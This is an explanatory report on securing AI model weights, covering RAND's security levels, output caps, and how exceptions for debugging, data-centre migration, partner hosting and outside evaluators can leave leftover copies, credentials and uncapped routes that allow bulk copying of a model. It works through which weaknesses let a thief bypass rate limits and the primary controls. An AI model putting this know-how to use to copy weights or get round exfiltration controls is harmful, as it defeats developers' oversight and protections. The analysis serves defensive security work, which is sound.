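# How exceptions to restricted weight access become permanent ways to copy AI models

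## What mediated access to model weights means

Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that an artificial intelligence (AI) model uses to calculate its output from an input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer. Companies that sell the use of their most capable models therefore keep the weights on servers they control, and customers send in text and get text back.

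A developer can put its own staff under a similar restriction, called mediated access, in which people and software use the weights only through an interface that returns limited outputs and never the weight files. An exception is approval for a named person or system to read or copy the weights directly, perhaps to debug a failure or to move a model to a new data centre. Some exceptions end with the job, but others leave behind a stored copy, a working credential and an open network route, which together let someone move the whole model out long afterwards.

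### Weights as files

Weights are stored as ordinary but very large files. Training software regularly saves a snapshot of them, called a checkpoint, so that a crash doesn't erase all the progress made so far. The finished model is also a checkpoint. Developers commonly keep these files in a bucket, a named container in cloud storage with its own rules about who can read and write to it. The files are often read by a program, such as the one that loads the weights onto the servers that handle customer requests. The program gets access through a service account, which is an account for software, and its credentials often last a long time.

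A weight copy is any stored data from which someone can rebuild a usable model, including backups and compressed versions. Even a careful developer has several copies. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, covers five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, the public service, and "on-premises" deployment, where another organisation runs the model independently.

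A program that can read every byte of a file can also write every byte somewhere else, so permission to read the weights is in practice permission to copy them. Encryption helps against someone who steals a disk, but it does little against an authorised reader, because the system decrypts the file for that person. The size of the file doesn't offer much protection by itself either, since a one-terabyte (1,000-gigabyte) model takes about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Copying also leaves the original in place, so nobody notices a missing file.

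The thief then needs little else. Nevo and colleagues list computing power to run the model, which they say costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the model's architecture, which an attacker might infer from the structure of the weights. They compare that running cost with the $78 million that OpenAI's 2023 model, GPT-4, reportedly cost to train. The copy runs without the developer's monitoring and usage restrictions, which operate on the developer's servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a copy can also reveal some of the research behind the model.

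Mediated access is possible because most work with a model does not require anyone to read the weight files. Customers who want answers and employees who test the model's behaviour need only its output. Nevo and colleagues base their argument for copy-resistant interfaces on this observation.

### RAND's five security levels

Nevo and colleagues defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to rate how much protection a set of controls gives. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker that the system can probably stop, which they describe by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

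| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but start with access |
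| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

For each level, they listed the controls they judged to be roughly the minimum. The lists draw on interviews with 32 experts and a review of published sources, and RAND offers them for calibration, not as a compliance standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but differed over details at SL3 and over fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. RAND judged SL5 unachievable in 2024. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later kept the five levels for weights and added a parallel set for research secrets.

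Mediated access begins at SL3. At SL2, a developer keeps weights on servers and off laptops, encrypts them, and records every sensitive interaction, but the whole relevant development team may have access. Researchers may copy the weights to another server, and untracked copies may exist, as long as the security team regularly searches for copies that break the rules or has a way to prevent them. These measures work against an outsider with $10,000 but not against a member of the development team. SL3 is the first level at which Nevo and colleagues count insiders among the attackers.

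### The SL3 rule and its three arrangements

At SL3, even authorised users get no direct read access to any copy of the weights, because read access "enables trivial copying". The developer keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed places, and employees cannot simply make another copy. Nevo and colleagues describe three arrangements that still let people work with the model. A security team may reject some of these or add others, but every interface to every copy must follow an approved arrangement.

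The most restrictive arrangement is a set of certified services, which are functions that the security team has reviewed and found hard to abuse for extracting the weights. For the public product, a service can simply take in text and return tokens or the scores behind them. Further training of the model requires more than this, so Nevo and colleagues suggest giving trusted researchers two functions. One runs the model forwards, taking in the input as lists of numbers and returning the results of the final layer. The other runs it backwards, taking in gradients for the final layer (the directions in which its results should change) and returning gradients for the input.

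Certifying a function is hard because reviewers have to work out what someone could extract with millions of calls, as well as check whether the code copies the file. If a function returns the weight at a given position, an engineer can copy the whole model by calling it once for every position. A function that accepts any loss function, the formula that scores a model's output during training, is also unsafe because the engineer can write a formula whose score reveals a weight.

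Research often needs code that no one has certified in advance. An output cap lets researchers run any code alongside the weights, inside a secure environment, by strictly limiting how much data can leave. In RAND's example, a server has one interface that only takes in code and data and another that returns results at no more than 400 kilobytes (KB) an hour. The security team does not have to understand the code, because the weights are too large to copy out quickly at that rate.

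The loosest arrangement is an isolated network. Engineers work freely with the weights and see unlimited outputs, but on machines with no outside connections. No storage device may enter or leave the room, so people can take out only what they remember or write on paper. Nevo and colleagues consider this promising for the most flexible work, though expensive and hard to scale. Strictly speaking, it is direct access inside a sealed room, so the protection depends on the room's isolation and the search at the door, and is lost if someone later runs a network cable into the room.

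A developer sometimes has to copy a whole model, for example to set up a new data centre. RAND's SL3 list allows this if several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, approve each instance. They must fix the number of copies in advance, and the copies must stay within the access control system. Nevo and colleagues concede that many existing workflows fit none of the three arrangements, because popular software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of a model's inner workings) gives its user the full weights.

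### What an output cap buys

Dividing a model's size by the output cap gives the time needed to copy the model out. At 400 KB an hour, about 3.5 gigabytes (GB) can leave in a year, so a 1 TB model would take about 285 years. Nevo and colleagues also describe this limit as "about 100 bits per second", but 400 KB an hour is about 890 bits, or 111 bytes, a second. They may have meant "bytes". The calculations below use the hourly figure.

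But a thief does not need the whole terabyte. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but a version with 4 bits per weight still performs decently, so the thief can leave three quarters of the data behind. Many models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of the network handle any one input. Nevo and colleagues warn that even a quarter of such a model might give an attacker dangerous capabilities. They advise developers to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of their actual size in memory, and preferably less.

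The tenfold discount probably already includes the saving from 4-bit storage, since it starts from the actual size in memory, but this is not quite clear. The two named savings, 4-bit storage and taking a quarter of the model, each reduce the size by a factor of four. Together they reduce it by a factor of sixteen, so ten is not a cautious figure. The table gives both readings for a 1 TB model with 16-bit weights. Its last column uses the 5 percent yearly allowance that RAND suggests at SL4, which is 50 GB for this model.

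| What the thief needs | Data to move | At 400 KB an hour | At 50 GB a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full files | 1 TB | 285 years | 20 years |
| A 4-bit version | 250 GB | 71 years | 5 years |
| A tenth of the actual size | 100 GB | 29 years | 2 years |
| A tenth of the 4-bit version | 25 GB | 7 years | 6 months |

Even seven years is a long time in a field where a model loses its lead within months. On these figures, the hourly limit protects a large model well enough, as long as it covers all outgoing data. It fits less well with RAND's other recommendation, from Nevo and colleagues, to keep total output below 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. A flow of 3.5 GB a year is 0.35 percent of 1 TB, but 3.5 percent of the 100 GB that a cautious developer should assume. To satisfy both recommendations, the developer would have to lower the limit to about 114 KB an hour.

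A per-person quota also needs a limit on the total. Nevo and colleagues mention a monthly quota of 1 GB for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts in all. One researcher who used the whole quota for theft would need more than eight years to take out 100 GB, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need only two months. The combined quota is 600 GB a year, far above the 1 percent ceiling.

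The method protects small models poorly. At 400 KB an hour, an attacker could copy a 10 GB model in under three years, and a tenth of it in about three and a half months. Nevo and colleagues write that rate limits may stop being tenable if dangerous capabilities come to fit into much smaller models. The method also does not work for research secrets, because an algorithmic idea can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe.

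The amount an exception can release depends on the speed of the uncapped connection, so lowering the cap further does not reduce it. The 10-gigabit link that copies 1 TB in 13 minutes is about eleven million times faster than the capped exit. An exception that opens such a link for 15 minutes can release more than the cap would let through in two centuries.

The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about rate limits. Some called them an extremely useful tool that need not hinder legitimate work much, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to that work. The arithmetic supports the first group on speed, but it doesn't show how much rate limits would hinder legitimate work. That depends on how often engineers need to move something large, such as when they migrate a model, which is impossible at 400 KB an hour.

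### The hardware cap at SL4

At SL3 the output cap applies to only one of three arrangements. A public service built on certified functions can send out as much text as its customers request, subject to monitoring and limits on each set of credentials. At SL4 Nevo and colleagues extend the cap to every connection. The weights sit in a physically separate "protected setup", which may be a single machine or a whole data centre, and hardware limits all outgoing data, for example through low-bandwidth cables. Total yearly output across all connections should stay below a set share of the size of the weights. Nevo and colleagues suggest 5 percent, but say that setting the figure properly needs more research.

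An administrator cannot lift a hardware limit with a configuration change, as they could a software limit. Anyone who wants to move a model quickly has to alter equipment in a guarded building. RAND's SL4 list also includes specialised hardware at each connection that can handle simple requests to run the model (and, if necessary, to train it) but cannot execute arbitrary code. This would seem to stop researchers from uploading their own programs from outside.

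For a 1 TB model, a cap of 5 percent a year allows 50 GB, or about 1.6 KB a second. In plain text, that is a few hundred tokens a second shared among all users of one protected setup, which is very little for a popular product. A developer could run many setups, each with its own copy of the model, and RAND allows for that. But if each setup has its own 5 percent, as the wording suggests, the allowances add up, so every extra copy weakens the cap a little even when it is fully compliant. An attacker with a foothold in twenty setups could take a different twentieth of the model from each and have all of it within a year, without any connection exceeding its limit.

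Nevo and colleagues suspect that standard cloud services cannot meet the SL4 requirements, although a more specialised service might. They also bar third parties from the weights altogether at this level, so a partner could not host the model.

### What developers say they do

Developers publish only outlines of their weight controls. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, lists encryption, continuous monitoring, multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logging for the weights of unreleased models. Only authorised personnel may use the interfaces to those weights. OpenAI limits the rate of this access, monitors it and regularly reviews the access controls. It runs models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) "with restricted egress by default", which means that the flow of data out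 of them is restricted by default.

Most of this resembles parts of RAND's SL3 list. OpenAI's list, which it calls non-exhaustive, does not include a ban on direct read access. It gives no figure for the rate limit or the number of approvers, and it does not identify which attackers the weight controls should stop or which they leave out. Restriction "by default" implies that OpenAI can lift it in particular cases, but the framework contains no rule for when. OpenAI promises detailed logging as part of its access controls for the weights, but says only that the step that grants access to the interfaces "may be monitored and logged".

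Anthropic has been more specific about attackers. In the report accompanying its May 2025 announcement *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, it presented its security measures as protection against non-state attackers. The announcement described more than 100 security controls for the third tier of safeguards in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties its precautions to the capabilities of its models. Two people must authorise access to the weights, and "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold them. Anthropic predicted in the report that the first implementation would almost certainly be imperfect.

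According to a passage reproduced in the LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, the policy's scope included criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". Its definition of a sophisticated insider covered anyone who had persistent access to the systems that process weights or could request time-limited access to them.

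An engineer who holds an exception fits that definition, and so does one who is entitled to ask for one. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to protect against insiders with significant access, and Nevo and colleagues give a senior member of the research team as an example. A developer could therefore meet Anthropic's standard without promising anything about the people who receive exceptions.

That passage probably predates the current policy. Anthropic introduced version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and version 3.2 on 29 April, so the exclusion may no longer appear in those words. The controls have also kept changing. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), offensive cyber capability drove more of the changes in Anthropic's latest risk report than anything else, and those changes included edits to the appendix on weight security.

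## The engineering requests that lead to exceptions

Developers publish some of the restrictions on their weights, but not when they lift them. Some exceptions arise from engineering work. An engineer looking for a fault may want to read the numbers inside the model, a new data centre needs a full copy, and so does a partner that runs the model on its own machines. Partner hosting is fairly well documented, but developers do not publish records of debugging or migration requests, so much of the detail about those is inferred from RAND's rules and cloud companies' instructions to their customers.

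### What counts as an exception

An exception exists only when someone with authority waives a rule against direct access to the weights, and a named person or system can then read or copy them. Access that doesn't meet all these conditions can be just as dangerous, but it has a different cause and needs a different remedy.

| Situation | Does the rule forbid the access? | Did anyone approve it? | Example |
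|---|---|---|---|
| Exception | Yes | Yes, for a named person or system | A manager lets an engineer read a checkpoint to find a fault |
| Authorised copy | No, the rule provides for it | Yes, through the rule's own procedure | Executives approve a copy for a new data centre |
| Emergency access | Yes | Only in advance, for emergencies in general | An engineer uses a sealed credential at night and explains it in the morning |
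| Gap in scope | No, the rule leaves these weights out | Nobody had to | The rule covers the finished model but not its compressed versions |
| Unapproved workaround | Yes | No | A researcher copies a checkpoint to a faster server |
| Misconfiguration | Yes | No, and nobody intended it | A storage setting lets every employee read a bucket |

Each exception has an approval on record, so a security team can review whether it is still needed. Workarounds and misconfigurations have no such record, so the team has to search the storage systems for copies of the weights and test who can read them. Both checks can miss a gap in scope, because the access breaks no rule. For example, OpenAI's published list of weight controls concerns unreleased models, so an auditor using only that list would not look at the weights of a released model.

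Emergency access is the arrangement most like an exception. Someone has agreed in advance that engineers may bypass the access restrictions during an outage, but nobody has evaluated each specific use. If an engineer still wants the access after the outage and a manager agrees, it becomes an ordinary exception.

### Hard cases

When a program fails, the operating system can save the contents of its memory to a file called a crash dump, which helps engineers find the cause. If the program had a model in memory, the dump may contain weights. Because nobody approved this copy, it is a misconfiguration rather than an exception if the rule covers dumps. If whoever wrote the rule thought only of checkpoints, it is a gap in the rule's scope. Large models usually run across several processors or machines, so a dump may contain only some of the weights. A dump from one of eight machines might hold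 an eighth of them. Dumps from two of those machines would then hold a quarter, the share that RAND warns about for mixture-of-experts models.

Suppose an engineer asks to read the dump, and a manager agrees, thinking it contains only error messages. The engineer can now read the weights in it, but the manager never decided to waive the rule about weights. It is better to treat this as a misconfiguration, because recording it as an exception would suggest that someone had considered the risk. It becomes an exception once someone with authority notices the weights and lets the engineer continue.

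A request for a higher output cap is easy to overlook because approving it doesn't change any file permissions. At 10 megabytes a second, a speed many home connections reach, 1.7 TB can leave in 48 hours. If an engineer can run any code next to the weights, raising the cap to that speed for a weekend amounts to permission to copy the model, so the approval should count as an exception.

Some direct reading of the weights needs no exception. The program that loads a model onto customer-facing servers reads every weight, and a sensible rule allows this as long as only reviewed code uses the program's service account. An engineer who wants to use that account's credential needs an exception. Similarly, the rule lets people read the weights freely inside RAND's isolated room, but they would need an exception to carry a disk out.

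A new rule can also create exceptions on the day it takes effect. A developer that adopts the SL3 rule has to rebuild, stop or exempt each workflow that fits none of RAND's three arrangements, and exempting it is quickest. These exemptions are hard to close later because the everyday work they support has no natural end, unlike an incident or a project.

### Debugging a production fault

Suppose a model starts returning nonsense to some customers an hour after an update. The engineer on call suspects that the weights on the affected servers are damaged. She wants to look at the raw tensors, the arrays of numbers that hold the weights.

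She can see from the customer interface that the answers are wrong, but not which tensor is at fault. If she wants the numbers themselves, an output cap is also a problem. One square array with 8,192 rows, at 16 bits per number, takes up 134 megabytes and would take two weeks to send out at 400 KB an hour. She could instead run a check next to the weights and send out only the result. To compare a tensor with a known good version, for example, she needs only a short digital fingerprint of each. Such checks may be enough for simple damage, and they are worth trying before anyone grants her more access. They are less useful when she doesn't yet know what to check for, because she has to write another test for every new idea while customers wait.

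An engineer can't quickly add a diagnostic function to the approved interface. At SL3, Nevo and colleagues require security staff to review every sensitive action before it happens, which they accept may cause a significant delay. At SL4, they also want at least 24 hours between proposing and approving any change to the interface's code, so that several people have time to spot a malicious one.

An engineer who needs a few tensors asks for permission to read the checkpoint and opens it in a standard debugging tool. RAND has warned that popular tools of this kind give their user the full weights. Her manager probably thinks he is approving a look at those few tensors, but the permission lets her copy the whole model.

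By the time the engineer finds the fault, the test machine may hold copies of the checkpoint and, for comparison, the previous version. There may also be a folder of extracted tensors and a network rule that lets the test machine reach the storage system. All of these remain if the security team withdraws her permission to read the original bucket.

Access granted during an outage is better tied to the end of the investigation than to the end of the outage, because engineers can often restore service quickly by going back to the previous version of the model, while the search for the cause continues for weeks. The access should also have a fixed end date in case nobody declares the investigation over. Whoever approves the access should also name the person who will delete the copies.

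Under RAND's rule, the engineer can still investigate in the isolated room. That works for a damaged file, but less well for a fault that appears only under live traffic. At SL4, Nevo and colleagues give the security team a veto over network and product decisions that might weaken security, so it could refuse the engineer's request. At SL5, they require that the developer never breach its security policies, even while the system is down. Their example of a forbidden breach is connecting an external device to the isolated network to debug a critical production problem. Following this requirement during an outage would be expensive for a company that sells access to its model, and few managers would want to do it.

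### Moving a model between clusters or clouds

The narrow interface really is too narrow for a migration, because the whole model has to move. RAND's SL3 copying procedure suits this case. Several people, including a senior executive, approve each instance of copying and set the number of copies in advance. The developer must also monitor and record the copying.

Nevo and colleagues also limit the ability to make copies to 20 people. They allow 50 people into the isolated network and 100 to run their own code under an output cap. The experts they interviewed disagreed strongly about such numbers. Some said that weights cannot be secure unless authorised access is cut to roughly the low tens of people. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

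A migration that follows the whole procedure is an authorised copy. It becomes an exception if the engineers need access that the procedure does not provide, which could easily happen. The transfer usually runs under a service account that can read the files at the old site, use their decryption key and write to the new site. The two networks also need a fast connection. If the account can read the weights outside the approved interfaces, someone has to waive the SL3 rule for it, even though the executives have already approved the copy.

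Cloud companies' instructions for customers' own models illustrate what a transfer can leave behind, such as stored files and new permissions. Google Cloud's *Deploy models with custom weights* has customers upload the model's files to a storage bucket in their own project before they deploy it. The instructions cover customised versions of models such as Llama and Gemma, whose developers publish the original weights, so theft matters less there. On Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for renting out AI models, copying a customised model can also create a new permission. If the customer encrypts the model with its own key, AWS (Amazon Web Services) gives Bedrock permission to use that key.

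A frontier developer's migration probably leaves similar things behind, on a larger scale. A migration approved to create one new copy may create three if the engineers also place a temporary copy at each end of the connection. A failed first attempt can add a partial copy, and an automatic backup may duplicate any of these. RAND's fixed number of copies does little good unless it includes the temporary ones.

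It is also unclear what "each instance" means for a model in daily use. Nevo and colleagues give duplicating a production model as an example of copying that needs approval. Read literally, this would require an executive to approve every extra server that loads the model when demand rises. A developer would more likely approve a maximum number of copies for a whole group of servers. That fits the wording about a predetermined number, but it means nobody judges each copy. Nevo and colleagues list quick copying between devices as an open question for the sealed hardware they propose at SL5.

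Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, a guide for customers who use Claude through Microsoft's cloud, describes a small version of the closing step. To change where their model runs, customers create a new deployment, send their traffic to it and delete the old one once the traffic has moved. This changes a service setting, and customers never touch the weights. A developer that moves the weights has more to delete: the temporary copies, the transfer account, its access to the key, the network connection and, unless the old site stays in use, the old copy.

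The old site is also the fallback if the new one fails, so the team has a good reason to keep everything for a while after the traffic has moved. An approval that ends "when the migration is complete" doesn't specify how long they can do so. A clearer approval would require the team to delete the old copy and close the connection after the new site has carried all the traffic for a set period, such as 14 days.

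### Hosting by a partner

The RAND report by Nevo and colleagues gives developers few ways to let partners hold model weights. At SL3, no third-party service may have access to the weights, but developers may store them with a cloud provider, on a network dedicated to sensitive data and on machines shared with no other organisation. These rules are compatible if the provider owns the machines but cannot read the weights on them. At SL4, third parties may not have access even to the protected setup around the weights. The report also covers on-premises deployment, and at SL5 Nevo and colleagues expect this to use sealed hardware that can run the model but cannot output its weights. In 2024, they knew of no such hardware.

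Companies host models for each other even though a developer could serve a cloud company's customers from its own machines. One reason is that some customers want their data to stay within a cloud they already trust. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* lets them build sensitive applications entirely inside AWS's security boundary, which requires AWS to have the model.

According to AWS's *Data protection*, after a developer delivers its model, AWS makes a "deep copy" of the developer's software for running and training the model. The copy goes into an account that the Bedrock team owns and operates. AWS keeps one account per developer in every region where Bedrock is available, and developers cannot access these accounts. AWS mentions only software, but a model cannot run without its weights, so the copy almost certainly includes them.

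The separation protects customers by preventing the developer from seeing their prompts. But the developer also cannot log in to count the copies of its model, check who reads them or delete them, so it must rely on AWS to do this. RAND's SL3 procedure requires copies to stay within the access control system. If that means the developer's own system, a copy in an AWS account does not meet the requirement.

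The same family of models can be under different control on the same cloud, as descriptions by AWS, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Anthropic show.

| Offer | Who operates the model | Further detail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Anthropic's staff cannot enter the infrastructure |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS handles sign-in, access control and billing |
| OpenAI models in Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | They run in Microsoft's cloud, with no connection to OpenAI's own services |
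| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | The service runs on Microsoft's infrastructure |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | The service runs on Anthropic's infrastructure |
| Claude on Google Cloud | Google or Anthropic | The customer chooses between two versions |

Anthropic offers all the Claude models in Foundry on its own infrastructure, but only some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models on Microsoft's, and none from the Fable or Mythos lines. Anthropic gives no reason, and caution about the weights is only one possibility. Bedrock offered models from both lines in June 2026, so any such caution did not extend to every cloud.

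Microsoft explains how its staff may read customer prompts that its systems have flagged for possible abuse. Reviewers use secure workstations, and a team manager must approve access as the need arises. Microsoft gives no comparable account of who can read the weights of the models it hosts. The explanation appears on a page about customer privacy, so the omission doesn't show that the controls are missing, but it means outsiders can check less about access to weights than about access to prompts.

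A model can also run in a customer's own cloud project without the customer getting the weights. Google Cloud lets a customer deploy some partners' models on infrastructure the customer pays for, but says that, unlike with an open model, the customer cannot export the weights. Access is still mediated, and Google Cloud, or whoever runs the underlying system, has to enforce the restriction.

Whether partner hosting counts as an exception depends on the developer's own rule. Bedrock's arrangement appears to depart from RAND's SL3 list, unless a technical barrier keeps AWS itself from reading the weights. If Anthropic's internal rule allows AWS to host the weights, each delivery is an authorised copy. In both cases, the partner's permission should end when the developer retires the model or withdraws consent, or when the contract expires, and the partner should then delete its copies.

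A cloud host can stop customers from using a model without deleting its files. The technology news site InfoQ (2026) reported that on 12 June 2026 AWS said Anthropic had asked it to revoke all users' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing a US export control directive. AWS can comply with such a request by refusing customers' calls while the files stay in its deployment accounts. A hosting agreement therefore needs a separate deadline for deleting the files and a way for the developer to confirm the deletion.

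If a company hosts a model abroad, local staff, and perhaps a foreign government, might also be able to reach a copy. In its security statement for OpenAI for Countries, a programme of partnerships with other nations, OpenAI promises that no person or organisation will gain access to its models without its direct approval, and that it will continuously oversee everyone with access. It says it will assess the risks before each deployment of a new model, and it accepts that some advanced models may be unsuitable for certain environments. But it does not say when an approval would end, or what would happen to a copy in another country after a partnership ended.

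### Access for outside evaluators

Developers also give access to outside organisations that test models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes a range of access for this work. The paper, written for the British defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts.

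With black-box access, evaluators send queries and see only the outputs, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal results, such as the scores behind each token. White-box access includes the weights, the architecture, the training data and the development documents. Black-box tests fit easily within mediated access, and grey-box tests can fit if the security team reviews what the interface returns. A developer needs an exception for white-box work if the evaluator receives the files, but not if they study the weights inside one of RAND's approved arrangements.

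Evaluators who test a model before its release typically work on development checkpoints, so giving them white-box access can expose a model the developer has not yet offered to anyone. Hurel and colleagues list "access persistence" as one of seven categories of security risk, alongside model theft and credential compromise. They include time-bound access among the principles behind their recommended controls.

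An evaluation may continue after the evaluator delivers its findings, because the developer may fix a problem and ask for another test, and a newer checkpoint may be ready by the time that test is over. Leaving the evaluator's account open throughout is convenient. Approving access to each checkpoint separately would take more work, but each grant would have its own end date, and the evaluator would have to delete one checkpoint before receiving the next.

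## When an exception becomes a standing path for bulk copying

The copies, credentials and connections that an exception leaves behind form a standing bulk-copy path when four conditions hold at the same time:

1. There is a weight copy from which someone could run the model.
2. A person or service account can read that copy and, if necessary, decrypt it.
3. A route fast enough for a whole model leads from the copy to somewhere outside the developer's control.
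4. Nothing closes the path at a set time.

To put a number on "fast enough," suppose a developer worries about any route that could carry a usable model away within a week. For a 1 TB model, a thief would need to move 100 GB after RAND's tenfold discount, so the threshold is about 165 KB a second. That is roughly 1,500 times the speed of RAND's capped exit, but slower than almost any office internet connection. Few routes will fall near this threshold, because any route that hasn't been deliberately capped will be fast enough.

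An end date written in an approval is enforced only if a system automatically withdraws the credential, shuts the connection or deletes the copy when that date arrives. A credential that renews itself gives access indefinitely, however short each renewal period is.

An enforced end date limits how long an attacker has to find the path and get hold of the credential. It doesn't make the path safe while it is open, because at 10 gigabits a second an attacker can copy 100 GB in 80 seconds, which is shorter than any useful exception.

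### What a finished migration can leave open

No developer has published a record of a migration that went wrong in this way, so the following case is hypothetical. A company moves a 1 TB model to a new data centre in March. The engineers give the transfer machine an uncapped connection to the new site. The machine also has an ordinary internet connection for software updates. The new site takes over all the traffic, the team deletes the old production copy after two weeks, and a manager closes the ticket. In July, the following may still be there:

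| What the migration needed | Why it is still there | Condition it meets |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary copy beside the transfer machine | The clean-up list named only the old production copy | Usable weight copy |
| A service account that can read the bucket and use its key | The team expects to move the next model with it | Identity that can read the copy |
| An uncapped connection from the transfer machine | Other jobs have started to use it | Fast route |
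| Approval "until the migration is complete" | Closing the ticket changed no setting | No enforced end |

The team did the visible part of the clean-up, and the new site works as planned. But anyone who gains control of the service account can now copy the model without using the narrow interface.

Removing any one of the four would close this path, but there may be others because the parts can combine in different ways. If four accounts can each read three leftover copies over two routes, there are 24 possible paths, and deleting one account leaves 18. To close them all, the company has to remove every copy, every account or every fast route. For a retired model, deleting every copy is the cleanest choice. A model in daily use always has copies and accounts that can read them, so protecting it depends on removing the fast routes.

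### Why the fastest path sets the protection

Leftover exceptions are a concern because an attacker who can reach several paths may choose among them. The time needed to copy a model is its size divided by the speed of the path, so the fastest path an attacker can reach determines how long the model is protected from that attacker.

The premise that attackers can choose their route agrees with how RAND classifies attacks. Nevo and colleagues include a category for bypassing the primary security system altogether, in which attackers reach the weights by a route that is "not top of mind to the security team".

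The time needed to steal a model depends on the size of the smallest version worth stealing and, if the path has several stages, roughly on the speed of the slowest one. Neither point changes the comparison between fast and slow paths much. A terabyte takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit link and centuries through the capped exit. Adding slow paths to a fast one saves almost no time. If a thief used a hundred capped exits alongside the link, the copy would finish less than a hundredth of a second sooner.

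Output caps are attractive because they work even against attacks nobody has thought of. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an adversary cannot have stolen more than 10 GB. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) cites Anthropic as a company that uses such limits for strong guarantees against theft, and recommends restricting and monitoring all outbound channels. The guarantee holds only if every channel is capped. With RAND's cap on every exit, at most 3.5 GB can leave in a year, but a single uncapped 10-gigabit link raises the maximum to 108 TB a day.

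*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also proposes tightening the limits without harming customers, by using the fact that ordinary language compresses well. The most capable models would send only a few bits at a time, as answers to questions from a weaker model that writes the full text. This could make theft through the capped exit many times slower, but it would not delay a thief who can use the uncapped link.

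The argument is about how long copying would take, not how likely an attacker is to reach the fast path. A security team could reasonably judge theft unlikely, because perhaps one forgotten account can use the link, compared with the thousands of customers who can use a capped interface. But the team would then be relying on keeping attackers away from a credential, and the output cap was meant to protect the weights even after that had failed.

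### Extra copies and alternative access

RAND's bypass category includes two kinds of weakness that exceptions commonly create. Nevo and colleagues call one "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data". Someone may have made such a copy deliberately, as a backup or for a research team, without the security team knowing about it or investing enough in protecting it. Other copies are kept by accident, such as checkpoints left over from training or a copy that a researcher meant to keep only briefly, and it's possible that nobody knows they exist.

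The other kind is "alternative (less secure) authentication or access schemes". Examples include the procedure for a lost security key, urgent access without the usual authorisation, and an administrator's access to another user's account. These schemes aren't inherently weaker than the normal login, but companies often neglect them. Experts also told Nevo and colleagues that some staff in operations or legal departments may hold "break glass" access to every relevant encryption key, even in systems with several layers of defence.

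Nevo and colleagues asked experts how likely a single operation using each type of attack would be to succeed. The table converts the experts' scores to the percentage ranges they represent and adds two other types of attack for comparison.

| Attacker | Extra copies | Alternative access | Exposed credentials | Flaws in encryption or authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 20–40% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Up to 20% |
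| Professional hackers, moderate effort | 20–40% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Up to 20% |
| Criminal syndicates and insiders | 40–60% | 20–40% | 60–80% | 20–40% |
| Leading state agencies, standard operation | Over 80% | 40–60% | Over 80% | 40–60% |
| Most capable states, top priority | Over 80% | 60–80% | Over 80% | 40–60% |

These estimates are rough summaries of expert opinion from 2024, and they count an attack as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even without obtaining them. They assume the victim is an average technology company with SL1 protection. A frontier developer should do better, but this is less true for a forgotten copy, which may sit in ordinary storage with ordinary protection while the developer concentrates on securing the main one.

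The experts rated extra copies as easier to exploit than alternative access for every class of attacker. A standing bulk-copy path can have both weaknesses. The hypothetical migration left an extra copy, an account that bypasses the approved interface, and the fast route, which is in neither of RAND's two descriptions.

### Objections to the argument

Developers encrypt stored weights, which protects a leftover copy from a thief whose account can read the bucket but not decrypt its contents. A transfer account can usually do both, so encryption usually won't stop a thief who controls one. The experts' estimates also suggest that attackers are more likely to succeed with exposed credentials than by exploiting flaws in the encryption itself.

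Encryption would protect the weights better if they stayed encrypted outside the chips that run the model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a preliminary draft for the non-profit SL5 Task Force, proposes this. The task force wants developers to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. The draft reports that current commercial chips fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, some of the protection depends on the host computer's main processor. The more than 20 leaders and experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) ranked hardware protection for models in use fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth.

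Another objection, that the fast route is internal, holds if every exit from the route's destination has a cap, because the slowest stage then limits the whole path. It fails in the hypothetical migration because the route leads to a machine with an ordinary internet connection. The developer therefore has to check the whole route to the outside, including any connection that someone adds later.

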